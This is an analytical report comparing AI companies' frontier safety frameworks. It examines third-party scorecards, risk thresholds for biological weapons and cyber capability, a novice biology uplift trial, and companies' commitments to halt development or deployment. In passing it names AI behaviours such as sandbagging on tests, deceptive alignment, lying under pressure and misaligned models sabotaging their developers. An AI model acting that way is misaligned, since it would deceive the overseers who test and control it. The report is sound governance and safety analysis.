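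Governance has the most room for improvement, with a median of 20% and a ceiling of 75%. SaferAI suggests that companies can draw on established governance precedents from other industries, while risk analysis may need methods that people are still developing. The ceiling for risk analysis is only 39%, so even a company that adopted all of its competitors' practices would fall far short of the benchmark.

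This makes it harder for a company to claim that better commitments are impractical, since a competitor has usually made them. But 54% is probably a generous estimate of what is achievable today, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion favors scores that were too lenient, and nobody has shown that one company could adopt all these provisions together. SaferAI leaves open whether any company will try, and says this depends partly on competition and regulation.

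### The Future of Life Institute's panel

The Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than frameworks. For the fourth edition, published in summer 2026, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They also drew on a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies returned. For the first time, xAI was among those that did not.

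Seven outside reviewers then graded the domains in which they had expertise. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so each reviewer decided which evidence mattered most. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic got 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C), Google DeepMind 2.01 (C) and Meta 1.32 (D+). Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

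In the safety frameworks domain, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Each of these is at least as good as the company's overall grade, so the panel thought frameworks were one of the things these companies do relatively well. The panel was harshest on existential safety, which covers the companies' plans for controlling systems at least as capable as humans. The best grade in that domain was a D+.

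The institute used SaferAI's four dimensions for this domain and consulted the evidence SaferAI had collected, but its own panel assigned the grades. Both trackers found that Anthropic and OpenAI have the best frameworks, but because of this overlap, their findings are not fully independent.

Four of the five companies' framework grades have risen since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI a D+. The improvement is odd because the reviewers also complained in 2026 that the same four companies had weakened earlier promises to pause, and that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on the complaint and took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments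 had replaced it.

One plausible explanation is that the newer documents are more detailed. The institute notes that companies expanded their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, and a panel with no fixed weights may have rewarded the added detail more than it penalized the weaker promises. At least one reviewer was also new. A rise of one or two grade steps is therefore weak evidence that the frameworks improved.

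Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for their safety frameworks, although neither has published one. DeepSeek got an F. The Future of Life Institute says all three companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. The individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so readers can't see which reviewers graded DeepSeek lower than the other two or how much they disagreed.

Some reviewers also have strong public positions. Sneha Revanur's organisation, Encode, campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". That doesn't make their grades wrong, but a panel less worried about catastrophe might have graded more generously. The institute also counts a company's willingness to answer its survey as one of the indicators, so companies that don't respond lose marks.

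### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman says on his site that he worries about powerful AI causing an existential catastrophe, and he scores companies on what they do to prevent one. Risk assessment makes up 27% of a company's score, preventing harm from scheming models 21%, and safety research 14%. Preventing misuse and preparing for extreme security threats make up 12% each, sharing information about risks 8%, and planning 6%.

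In July 2025, Anthropic had the highest overall score at 27%, followed by Google DeepMind with 21%, OpenAI with 17%, Meta with 5%, Microsoft and xAI with 3% each, and DeepSeek with 1%. The leaders earned most of their points for testing their models and publishing research. No company scored more than 8% for preparing against scheming, and the highest score for security was 5%.

Stein-Perlman says on AI Lab Watch that he endorses the words more than the numbers, and that the scores and weights are "largely judgment calls". In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that announced the scorecard, he adds that he doesn't "feel great about the numbers". One reader answered that it was silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 37% or even 100% would mean. Someone in the same thread defended the numbers as much better than nothing. That seems about right for large gaps,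 such as 27% against 3%, but not for small ones. The scorecard is also getting old. It was last updated in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Why the rankings differ

| Company | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | Future of Life Institute, overall | Same index, frameworks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C | C |
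| Meta | 21% | 5% | D+ | C- |
| Microsoft | 18% | 3% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 3% | F | D |

The trackers disagree about how Meta compares with Google DeepMind. SaferAI puts Meta just ahead, while AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind about four times Meta's score.

SaferAI grades only the frameworks. It found that Meta's contains more explicit commitments on modeling risks and on monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch gives credit for tests and research. It gave Google DeepMind 29% for risk assessment and 56% for research, and gave Meta 1% and 28%. Research accounts for almost four of Meta's five points.

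SaferAI used to take a similar approach. Its first ratings, in 2024, counted all public documents, including system cards and research papers. It later narrowed the scope because companies differ greatly in how much they publish, so counting everything could favour the larger ones, and because a paper may describe a single experiment while a framework is a standing commitment. The narrower scope is sensible for judging commitments, but it leaves out most of what Google DeepMind does well.

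SaferAI's scores are also very close, with Meta averaging 21.25 across the four dimensions and Google DeepMind 20.5. If all 65 criteria had the same weight, moving one from 25% to 50% would change a company's total by about 0.4 points, so regrading two borderline criteria this way could reverse the order. The real weights vary, but the two companies are effectively tied. The institute's panel, which graded under the same four headings, put Google DeepMind slightly ahead.

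The trackers disagree just as much about Microsoft, though this gets less attention. Anthropic scores about twice as high as Microsoft at SaferAI and nine times as high at AI Lab Watch. Companies' written policies differ less than their testing and research, presumably because a decent policy is much easier to produce than a serious testing programme.

The weights affect the ranking within SaferAI's table too. If governance didn't count, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 29%, and G42 would fall from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

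### How much weight the scores can bear

SaferAI compares the companies' frameworks with risk management in other dangerous industries. A company could fairly object that those industries have had decades to learn from their accidents, while its own field is a few years old and nobody has a comparable record of models helping people make weapons. SaferAI accepts much of this. It calls the benchmark aspirational and says low scores may be natural at this stage. It defends the benchmark by arguing that regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from those industries. It also argues that AI companies may not get the chance to learn slowly from accidents, because some of the harms could be irreversible.

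An easier benchmark produced very different scores. In an earlier comparison published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, researchers scored company policies against 42 practices from the British government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The best company met 82% of them, and several met far fewer. A score like 34% is therefore a poor measure of safety in absolute terms. The comparisons between companies, and between the median and the peer ceiling, are more informative because they depend less on how strict SaferAI's criteria are.

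SaferAI admits that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) isn't always sharp, and that reasonable people could score the same passage differently. Its researchers discussed the scores until few disagreements remained, and they published the quotations and reasoning behind every one. Readers can therefore check any score, which they can't do with the institute's confidential grades. The scorers could still share a bias, since they work for the same organisation and use the same checklist.

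The criteria measure whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could score well for defining its thresholds and still set them too high to catch a dangerous model in time. It could also promise a third-party audit and then choose an incompetent auditor. SaferAI gives both examples and says judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work.

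A company's practices may be better or worse than its framework suggests. SaferAI points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to share its test results. Other companies may do more than they disclose, but SaferAI replies that its criteria cover practices they ought to make public anyway. A low score then means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is reasonable if the score is for the document, but readers who see a ranking of companies will tend to assume it shows how safe they are.

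SaferAI helped to write G42's framework and then ranked it third, ahead of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. SaferAI discloses that help in a footnote to its paper, but doesn't say there whether the same people worked on both the framework and the ranking.

The result may have an innocent explanation, because a company that takes advice from risk management specialists will probably include the roles and procedures that a risk management checklist covers. G42's best dimension is governance, where it scored 38% to OpenAI's 35%. But in that case the score partly measures how closely G42 followed SaferAI's advice. Neither AI Lab Watch nor the Future of Life Institute grades G42, so their scorecards can't be used to check the result. Until someone outside SaferAI scores the framework, its third place deserves less trust than the other rankings in the table.

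The table describes the frameworks as they stood in late 2025. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company comprehensively rewrote in February 2026, after the assessment closed. The Future of Life Institute says SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

### Scoring conduct instead of documents

A separate academic study scored sixteen companies on an older pledge, the eight voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It used its own detailed rubric for each commitment and based the scores on what the companies had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. These sixteen companies are not the same group as the sixteen that signed in Seoul, though many signed both pledges.

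OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average was 54% in the published version of the study and 52% in an earlier one. These scores are much higher than SaferAI's median of 18%, but the two studies used different standards, so the gap doesn't show that the companies' conduct is better than their written frameworks. The study's rubric measured companies against the White House commitments, which were separate from the Seoul ones. SaferAI measured frameworks against the practice of other industries, which is a much higher standard than anything the companies had agreed to.

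The sixteen companies scored an average of only 17% on protecting model weights, and eleven of them got zero. This result is the most relevant to the Seoul commitments, since both pledges mention protecting weights. Some of the zeros may reflect silence more than poor security, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail.

The Future of Life Institute left protection of model weights out of its index because companies rarely disclose enough to assess it. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would therefore lose marks in the White House study, with no effect on its index score.

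## How the frameworks define intolerable risk

In the Seoul commitments, the companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed that they should explain the thresholds, give examples, take outside input and make it possible to tell when a model has breached one.

Most of the published frameworks contain thresholds, but the companies did much less beyond setting them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI found that only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios of how a model could lead to a disaster. For example, xAI breaks the making of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps.

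SaferAI also looked for public consultation or guidance from regulators on how much risk to accept, and eleven of the twelve companies scored zero. Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning research and industry forums. Companies may have talked to officials privately, but their frameworks don't show what the officials advised or whether it changed a threshold.

### From a threat to a safeguard

A company usually starts with a threat model, a plausible account of how an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. In one common threat model, someone with a little scientific training uses an AI model's advice to make a known pathogen. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the company's threat models.

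The company then sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do for this to happen. Google DeepMind looks for the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. OpenAI has two levels, "High" for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for those that open up unprecedented new routes.

Companies then use evaluations to test whether a model has reached a threshold. They may ask the model expert-written questions, have it carry out tasks on its own, or compare how people perform with and without its help. The tests need to bring out everything the model can do, because a determined attacker will try to do the same. They also need repeating. Microsoft promises to re-evaluate its models at least every six months, and Naver every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

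If a model reaches the threshold, the company must apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI requires them before it deploys a model with High capability, and it also requires suitable security during development. For a model with Critical capability, it requires safeguards during development even if it does not plan to release it.

Crossing a capability threshold is not intolerable in itself. OpenAI can release a model that reaches its High threshold once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. What OpenAI would refuse to do therefore depends on both how capable the model is and how good its safeguards must be. SaferAI gave OpenAI the highest score, 75%, for describing what its safeguards against misuse should achieve. OpenAI says they should withstand attempts to get around them, detect harmful use and restrict some access to vetted users. Meta got 10% because it refers only to reducing risk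 to "moderate levels".

By METR's count, all but three of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds. The exceptions are Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's. Cohere and NVIDIA estimate risk instead. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to get a risk score, while Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high. Either system could produce a threshold if the company named a score or rating it would not accept. Neither company appears to have done this clearly, since SaferAI gave both only 10% for describing how much risk they would tolerate.

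METR counts xAI among the nine, but the xAI thresholds it quotes measure how a model behaves. To be deployed, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on xAI's internal biology and chemistry benchmark. For loss of control, xAI requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone who can run the tests can easily check these limits, but they are less useful as measures of danger. One answer could be far more dangerous than another, and a model that lied 49% of the time on MASK would pass.

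SaferAI nevertheless states that no company specifies a measurable threshold for safeguards against misuse, and it gave xAI 0% on that criterion. Both the claim and the score are hard to reconcile with the 1-in-20 limit. The criterion asks for a numerical target for every risk threshold, and xAI does not have one for each, but the limit probably deserved some credit.

### Which risks the frameworks cover

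The table follows METR's December 2025 list. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Google DeepMind has since published another version of its framework, dated 17 April 2026 according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

| Company | Biological, chemical and similar weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN | Listed, but no threshold | Yes | |
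| OpenAI | Biological and chemical | Yes | Yes | |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Harmful manipulation, misalignment |
| Magic | Biological | Yes | Yes | Models that copy and sustain themselves |
| Naver | Biochemical, as an example of misuse | | | Loss of control |
| Meta | Biological and chemical | Yes | Only as something that could increase other capabilities | |
| G42 | Biological | Yes | | |
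| Cohere | | Malware, insecure code | | Child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination |
| Microsoft | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Other advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | CBRN | Yes | Yes | |
| xAI | CBRN | Yes | | Loss of control |
| NVIDIA | CBRN | Yes | | Persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination |

Eleven of the twelve companies cover biological or chemical weapons in their frameworks. Only six treat automated AI research as a danger in its own right. The worry is that AI could speed up its own development until people can no longer supervise it properly or prepare safeguards in time.

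Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation. OpenAI used to treat it as a category of severe risk, but *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company had stopped. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability. OpenAI separately lists subjects that need more research, including nuclear and radiological weapons and "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in tests than it would in real use. None of the subjects on this second list has a High or Critical threshold.

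Some frameworks include risks without setting a usable threshold for them. Anthropic wrote that the right threshold and safeguards for cyber operations were not yet clear and promised to keep assessing the risk. Google DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory". Its misalignment levels are only illustrative, and it states that it attaches no criteria for acceptable risk to them.

Companies that cover the same risk may also set very different thresholds for it. In AI research, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it is as useful as giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it can fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and Amazon's if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier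 models. A model could easily cross the first two and remain well below Amazon's.

For cyberattacks, OpenAI's High threshold requires a model to automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or to automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that AI could help human hackers enormously before it automates their work. The objection is reasonable because a criminal group that works ten times faster with a model's help is dangerous even if people still do part of the job. Magic's threshold would cover that case, since it includes any model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new vulnerabilities or breaking critical infrastructure to a tenth or less.

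### Five thresholds for biological weapons

The biological thresholds look much more alike. Nearly all of them concern "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using a model. For each of five companies, the table shows the level that comes closest to describing a beginner who wants to make a known weapon.

| Company and level | Who gets help | What counts as enough | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
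| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" assistance that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | The model can "significantly help" them create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Not stated in the threshold |
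| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Meta, first outcome | Small groups with low or moderate skills | They succeed at complex biological or chemical work, or can "consistently execute" complex laboratory protocols | What is possible without the model, which must "uniquely enable" the threat |
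| Microsoft, High | A medium-skilled person, for instance with a science education | "Meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering a known weapon | Not stated in the threshold |

Most of these companies also define more serious risk levels. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and Anthropic's CBRN-4 level covers help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Microsoft's Critical level includes a model that "significantly lowers the barriers" for a low-skilled person.

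The comparison in the last column can decide whether a model's risk counts as intolerable. OpenAI compares against a fixed year, so a new model cannot look harmless merely because earlier models already helped novices. Meta's word "uniquely" could allow a new model to look harmless for that reason, since help that people can get elsewhere may not count.

### What a laboratory trial can settle

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of experiment these definitions seem to call for. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a laboratory stand-in that makes cells glow green.

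The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models had no safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The other half could use the internet, but the researchers blocked their access to AI. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols and no help from the staff.

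Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be statistically significant.

Far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a slight hindrance or more than a doubling.

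The estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% success rate by that figure gives about 8.7%, which would mean about two more people succeeding in every hundred.

This result does not cross Meta's threshold, and the answer is clearer than under the other four frameworks. A 5.2% success rate is far from executing protocols "consistently", and the models did not "uniquely enable" anything that the internet group couldn't do. Meta's scenario is about small groups, though, and the participants worked alone, so a team might have done better.

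**OpenAI.** The trial matches OpenAI's threshold well because the participants were novices and the control group had no language models, much like people in 2021. The main result shows no meaningful assistance. The estimate of 1.4 is harder to interpret because OpenAI hasn't defined how much help is meaningful. The forum post points out that the threshold could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. Even if a few successes are enough, the 4 people who succeeded with models don't show that the threshold was met, because 5 succeeded without them.

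**Anthropic.** The same problem arises with "significantly help". The models' help with the core tasks was not statistically significant, but an increase of 40% might well be significant in the everyday sense. Anthropic's threshold also includes obtaining and deploying a weapon, which the trial didn't test. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project.

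**Microsoft.** The answer depends partly on how one classifies the participants. About four in five were studying or had studied science or a related subject, which makes them medium-skilled by Microsoft's example, but few had much experience in biology. The trial found no clear uplift in completing the work, but participants with models did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and Hong and colleagues concluded that models made it easier to get started. Somebody could cite this as evidence of lower barriers for low-skilled people, the wording Microsoft uses for its Critical level. The evidence would be weak because so few participants finished, but the definitions don't rule out that reading.

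**Google DeepMind.** An outsider cannot work out the answer. The company has to estimate how much additional harm the uplift would cause, so a small increase in success could matter if many people tried or if each success could kill thousands. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the same approach of estimating the additional harm from helping a particular kind of attacker in a given scenario. The trial provides one number for this estimate, but the threshold does not specify the details of the scenarios or how much harm counts as "severe".

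Before the results came out, subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted a much larger effect. They expected 27% of people with models to complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. Most people would call that difference meaningful, so it would probably have crossed OpenAI's and Microsoft's thresholds. It might not have crossed Meta's, because almost three in four people with models would still have failed.

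The choice of test also matters. METR notes that OpenAI had described versions of its deep research tool without safeguards as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The trial suggests that strong performance on biology benchmarks can overstate how much models help beginners in a laboratory. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

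But the trial may also understate the danger. Two-fifths of the people with models never uploaded an image for analysis, and more skilled users might have got more help from the models. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as an estimate of the worst case, especially as models and users improve. The trial tested beginners using mid-2025 models, so a company would need new tests to apply its threshold to a later model.

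### Harm without a probability

A capability threshold should be based on a decision about how much risk is acceptable, which SaferAI calls the risk tolerance. Its example of a complete risk tolerance is a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year, which specifies a harm, a probability and a period.

Most of the companies that use numbers quantify only the size of the harm. xAI refers to attacks with weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against vital infrastructure, that would kill over 100 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. For OpenAI, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither company has stated what probability of such an event it would accept.

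Without a probability threshold, the harm figure cannot determine when to stop. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing an attack that kills 100 people, and another has a 1 in 10 million chance. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year for the first model and 0.00001 for the second. xAI would presumably release only the second, but its definition doesn't specify the highest probability it would accept.

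The missing probability also makes the companies difficult to compare. xAI starts counting at a hundred deaths and OpenAI at thousands, but which company is stricter also depends on the probability each accepts, and neither has published one. Suppose xAI accepted a 1% annual chance of killing 100 people and OpenAI accepted a 0.01% annual chance of killing 1,000. The expected toll would be 1 death a year at xAI and 0.1 at OpenAI, which would make OpenAI the stricter company.

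California's legislators also set no minimum probability when they defined catastrophic risk in SB 53, a law on frontier AI. The law defines such a risk partly by death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and it requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material".

SaferAI scored risk tolerances and thresholds separately. These are its scores on five of the relevant criteria:

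| Company | Tolerance described in words | Tolerance includes a probability | Risk thresholds in words | Risk thresholds in numbers | Case that thresholds and safeguards keep risk within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 25% | 0% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 25% | 10% | 50% |
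| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Meta does best at describing its risk tolerance in words because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each risk area. Google DeepMind does badly there because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. But it leads in the last column because it explains how its security requirements relate to particular threats.

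The few points companies got in the probability column are generous. Meta got 10% for saying it hoped to encourage research on measuring risks and benefits. OpenAI and Magic got points for defining severe harm partly in numbers, although xAI did much the same and got none. All twelve companies scored zero on a stricter criterion, which required a risk tolerance with numbers for both severity and probability.

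### Whether better thresholds are possible

SaferAI mainly objects that outsiders cannot verify standards such as "severe", "acceptable" or "meaningful uplift". If a company releases a model that gives novices some help, it can always say the help wasn't meaningful. Regulators and the public then have little basis for disagreeing, and the company's own staff may not know whether the safeguards are strong enough.

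In its framework, Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds provide "important flexibility" while people are still learning how to assess frontier AI, and that they work across different models and settings. SaferAI accepts that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet. It also mentions the argument that rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk, for example if a number chosen too early turns out to measure the wrong thing.

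The laboratory trial gives this defence some support. After eight weeks of work with 153 people, Hong and colleagues could not tell whether language models slightly hinder novices or more than double their chances of success. To calculate the annual probability of a mass-casualty attack, a company would also have to estimate how many people would try, whether they could obtain the materials and whether anybody would stop them, so a precise figure would rest largely on guesses.

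The defence is weaker for capability thresholds, because some companies have put numbers in theirs. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research includes making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power who has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. "Substantial chance" is still vague, but a tester would know what sort of attacker to simulate. Google DeepMind used more specific figures in an earlier version of its framework and later removed them.

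A company could also decide in advance how to handle an uncertain result. For example, it might treat the biological threshold as crossed unless a trial rules out a doubling of novices' success. Hong and colleagues' trial did not rule this out, since its upper estimate was 2.62, so the models it tested would have crossed the threshold. They would have stayed below it if the company had instead required a statistically significant increase.

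Choosing between these rules means deciding who should bear the risk of a mistake, and a company can do that before the science improves. Google DeepMind does something similar in its illustrative misalignment levels, which apply when the company "cannot rule out" that a model would significantly undermine human control. None of the five biological thresholds, as METR quotes them, contains such a rule.

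## The promise to halt development or deployment

In paragraph IV, the companies promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. METR found in December 2025 that nine of the twelve published frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six of the twenty companies that had signed the pledge set both kinds of conditions.

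### Why halting development costs more

A company that halts only deployment loses some revenue for a while, but it keeps the model and can release it when the safeguards are ready. Halting development also stops training, which leaves expensive hardware idle or doing less valuable work, lets rivals gain ground, and delays later models that would have built on this one.

METR gives two reasons why a company might have to halt development, both involving risks that halting deployment does not address. First, thieves can steal an unreleased model, so it is hazardous to keep making it more capable while security is weak. Second, developers can detect and address some risks, such as deceptive alignment, only during training, so it is especially dangerous to continue without safeguards.

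Several companies would halt development only if their security against theft is inadequate. A footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allows training to continue if security meets the required standard, even if the safeguards against misuse do not. G42 also pauses development only if its security falls short. For misuse risks, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires deployment safeguards "only for external deployment, not further development".

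Relying on security makes sense for misuse, since criminals can't misuse a model they can't reach. It makes less sense for a model that might deceive its developers or sabotage their work, because the model still has contact with the company's own staff and systems. Anthropic partly accounts for this, since at its first AI research threshold it must also argue in writing that it has reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards for large-scale internal use of a model that reaches one of its AI research thresholds, but still not for further development.

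### What the companies wrote

| Company | Halting deployment | Halting development | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | "we will pause development and deployment" | The same sentence | Mitigation practices "evolve to meet the risk" |
| Anthropic | "we will de-deploy the model" if interim measures fail | "we will pause training" if security falls short | The company meets the relevant standard |
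| OpenAI | "We do not deploy" models with High capability until safeguards are sufficient | "halt further development" at Critical capability | For development, OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
| Meta | "Do not release" at the High level | "we will stop development" at the Critical level | For development, Meta has identified adequate mitigations |
| G42 | Deployment "must be restricted" if safeguards fall short | Development "must be paused" if security falls short | Not stated, but presumably the required level |
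| Google DeepMind | Risk is acceptable "if, for example", safeguards have made it so | Risk is acceptable "if, for example", security is adequate | Not stated |
| Amazon | "we will not deploy the model" | None | Amazon has identified and implemented more safeguards |
| Naver | Some systems "should not be deployed" | None | Not stated |
| xAI | Limits on answers to dangerous questions and on dishonesty | None | Not stated, but presumably a score within the limit |
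| Magic | Not counted by METR | "delaying or pausing development in the worst case" | Magic has mitigated or contained the capability |
| NVIDIA | None | "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" | Not stated |
| Cohere | None | None | |

METR's counts group together very different statements. Microsoft and NVIDIA both count as having conditions for halting development, although only Microsoft has promised to stop. Google DeepMind counts in both the development and deployment groups because of a passage that gives examples of when the company would accept a risk. The passage doesn't mention halting, so readers have to infer that the company would stop otherwise. Magic arguably belongs in the deployment group too, because it requires mitigations before it makes a dangerous model widely available.

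### How firm the promises are

The strength of each promise depends largely on what triggers the halt. Microsoft promises to halt if it identifies a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", which is a broad condition but relies on Microsoft's own judgment. OpenAI would halt development when a model reaches a Critical threshold, before anyone has tested the model's safeguards, because OpenAI has not yet decided what safeguards would be enough. Meta would stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment.

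Anthropic also treats a model as having crossed a threshold if the company cannot show that the model is far enough below it. This rule for inconclusive tests is unusual among the frameworks.

Magic's trigger for a halt is the easiest for outsiders to check. The company promises to halt development if its models exceed 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and it has not developed adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, until those tests are ready. The benchmark measures ordinary programming skill rather than dangerous capabilities, but Magic cannot avoid this halt by delaying the tests.

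The companies' wording ranges from "will" and "must" to much weaker phrases. SaferAI argues that a company should commit to pausing development or deployment until its safeguards are sufficient. It found that most companies instead use expressions such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. OpenAI's "halt further development" reads like an order, but it appears in a column of "safeguard guidelines".

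A firm commitment may also apply only after other steps have been tried. If Anthropic cannot meet its stricter standard immediately, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer may first approve interim measures that provide the same level of assurance. These might include blocking certain answers or using a less capable model for some subjects. If such measures are inadequate, the company withdraws the model or, if the problem is security, deletes the weights. It expects to need this only rarely.

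Those two officers also decide whether the safeguards meet the standard. If they decide to proceed, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, before the company goes ahead. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". The board may reverse that decision. SaferAI found that most frameworks do not make clear who has the final say or a veto. The decision to halt would therefore often fall to an executive who is also planning a launch.

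The frameworks also differ in what must happen before work resumes. Amazon must first identify and implement more safeguards, and Anthropic must put its security standard in place and establish that it is sufficient for the model. Meta's wording is looser, since the company can resume development once it has "identified" adequate mitigations. OpenAI's halt applies until it has "specified" suitable safeguards, although a separate provision requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI has not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities, and the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

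Meta can also end a halt by revising its framework. When a model appears to enable a catastrophic scenario, Meta pauses development and checks whether any other barrier would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds new scenarios to the framework and assesses the model again. This could be an honest correction, because the original scenario may have left out a step that the model cannot perform. But a company that wants to resume work has an incentive to find such a step, and Meta would be changing its standard while assessing a particular model against it.

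### Marginal-risk clauses

At least five of the six companies that cover both kinds of halt also say they might not need to stop, depending on what other companies' models can already do or how well protected those models are. These marginal-risk clauses concern the risk a model adds to what is already available.

Anthropic's clause is in a footnote to the rules on changing its policy. It covers the possibility that another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If that posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it lowered them, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The footnote doesn't require Anthropic to keep its safeguards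 stronger than the other developer's.

That version remained in force until February 2026, when Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

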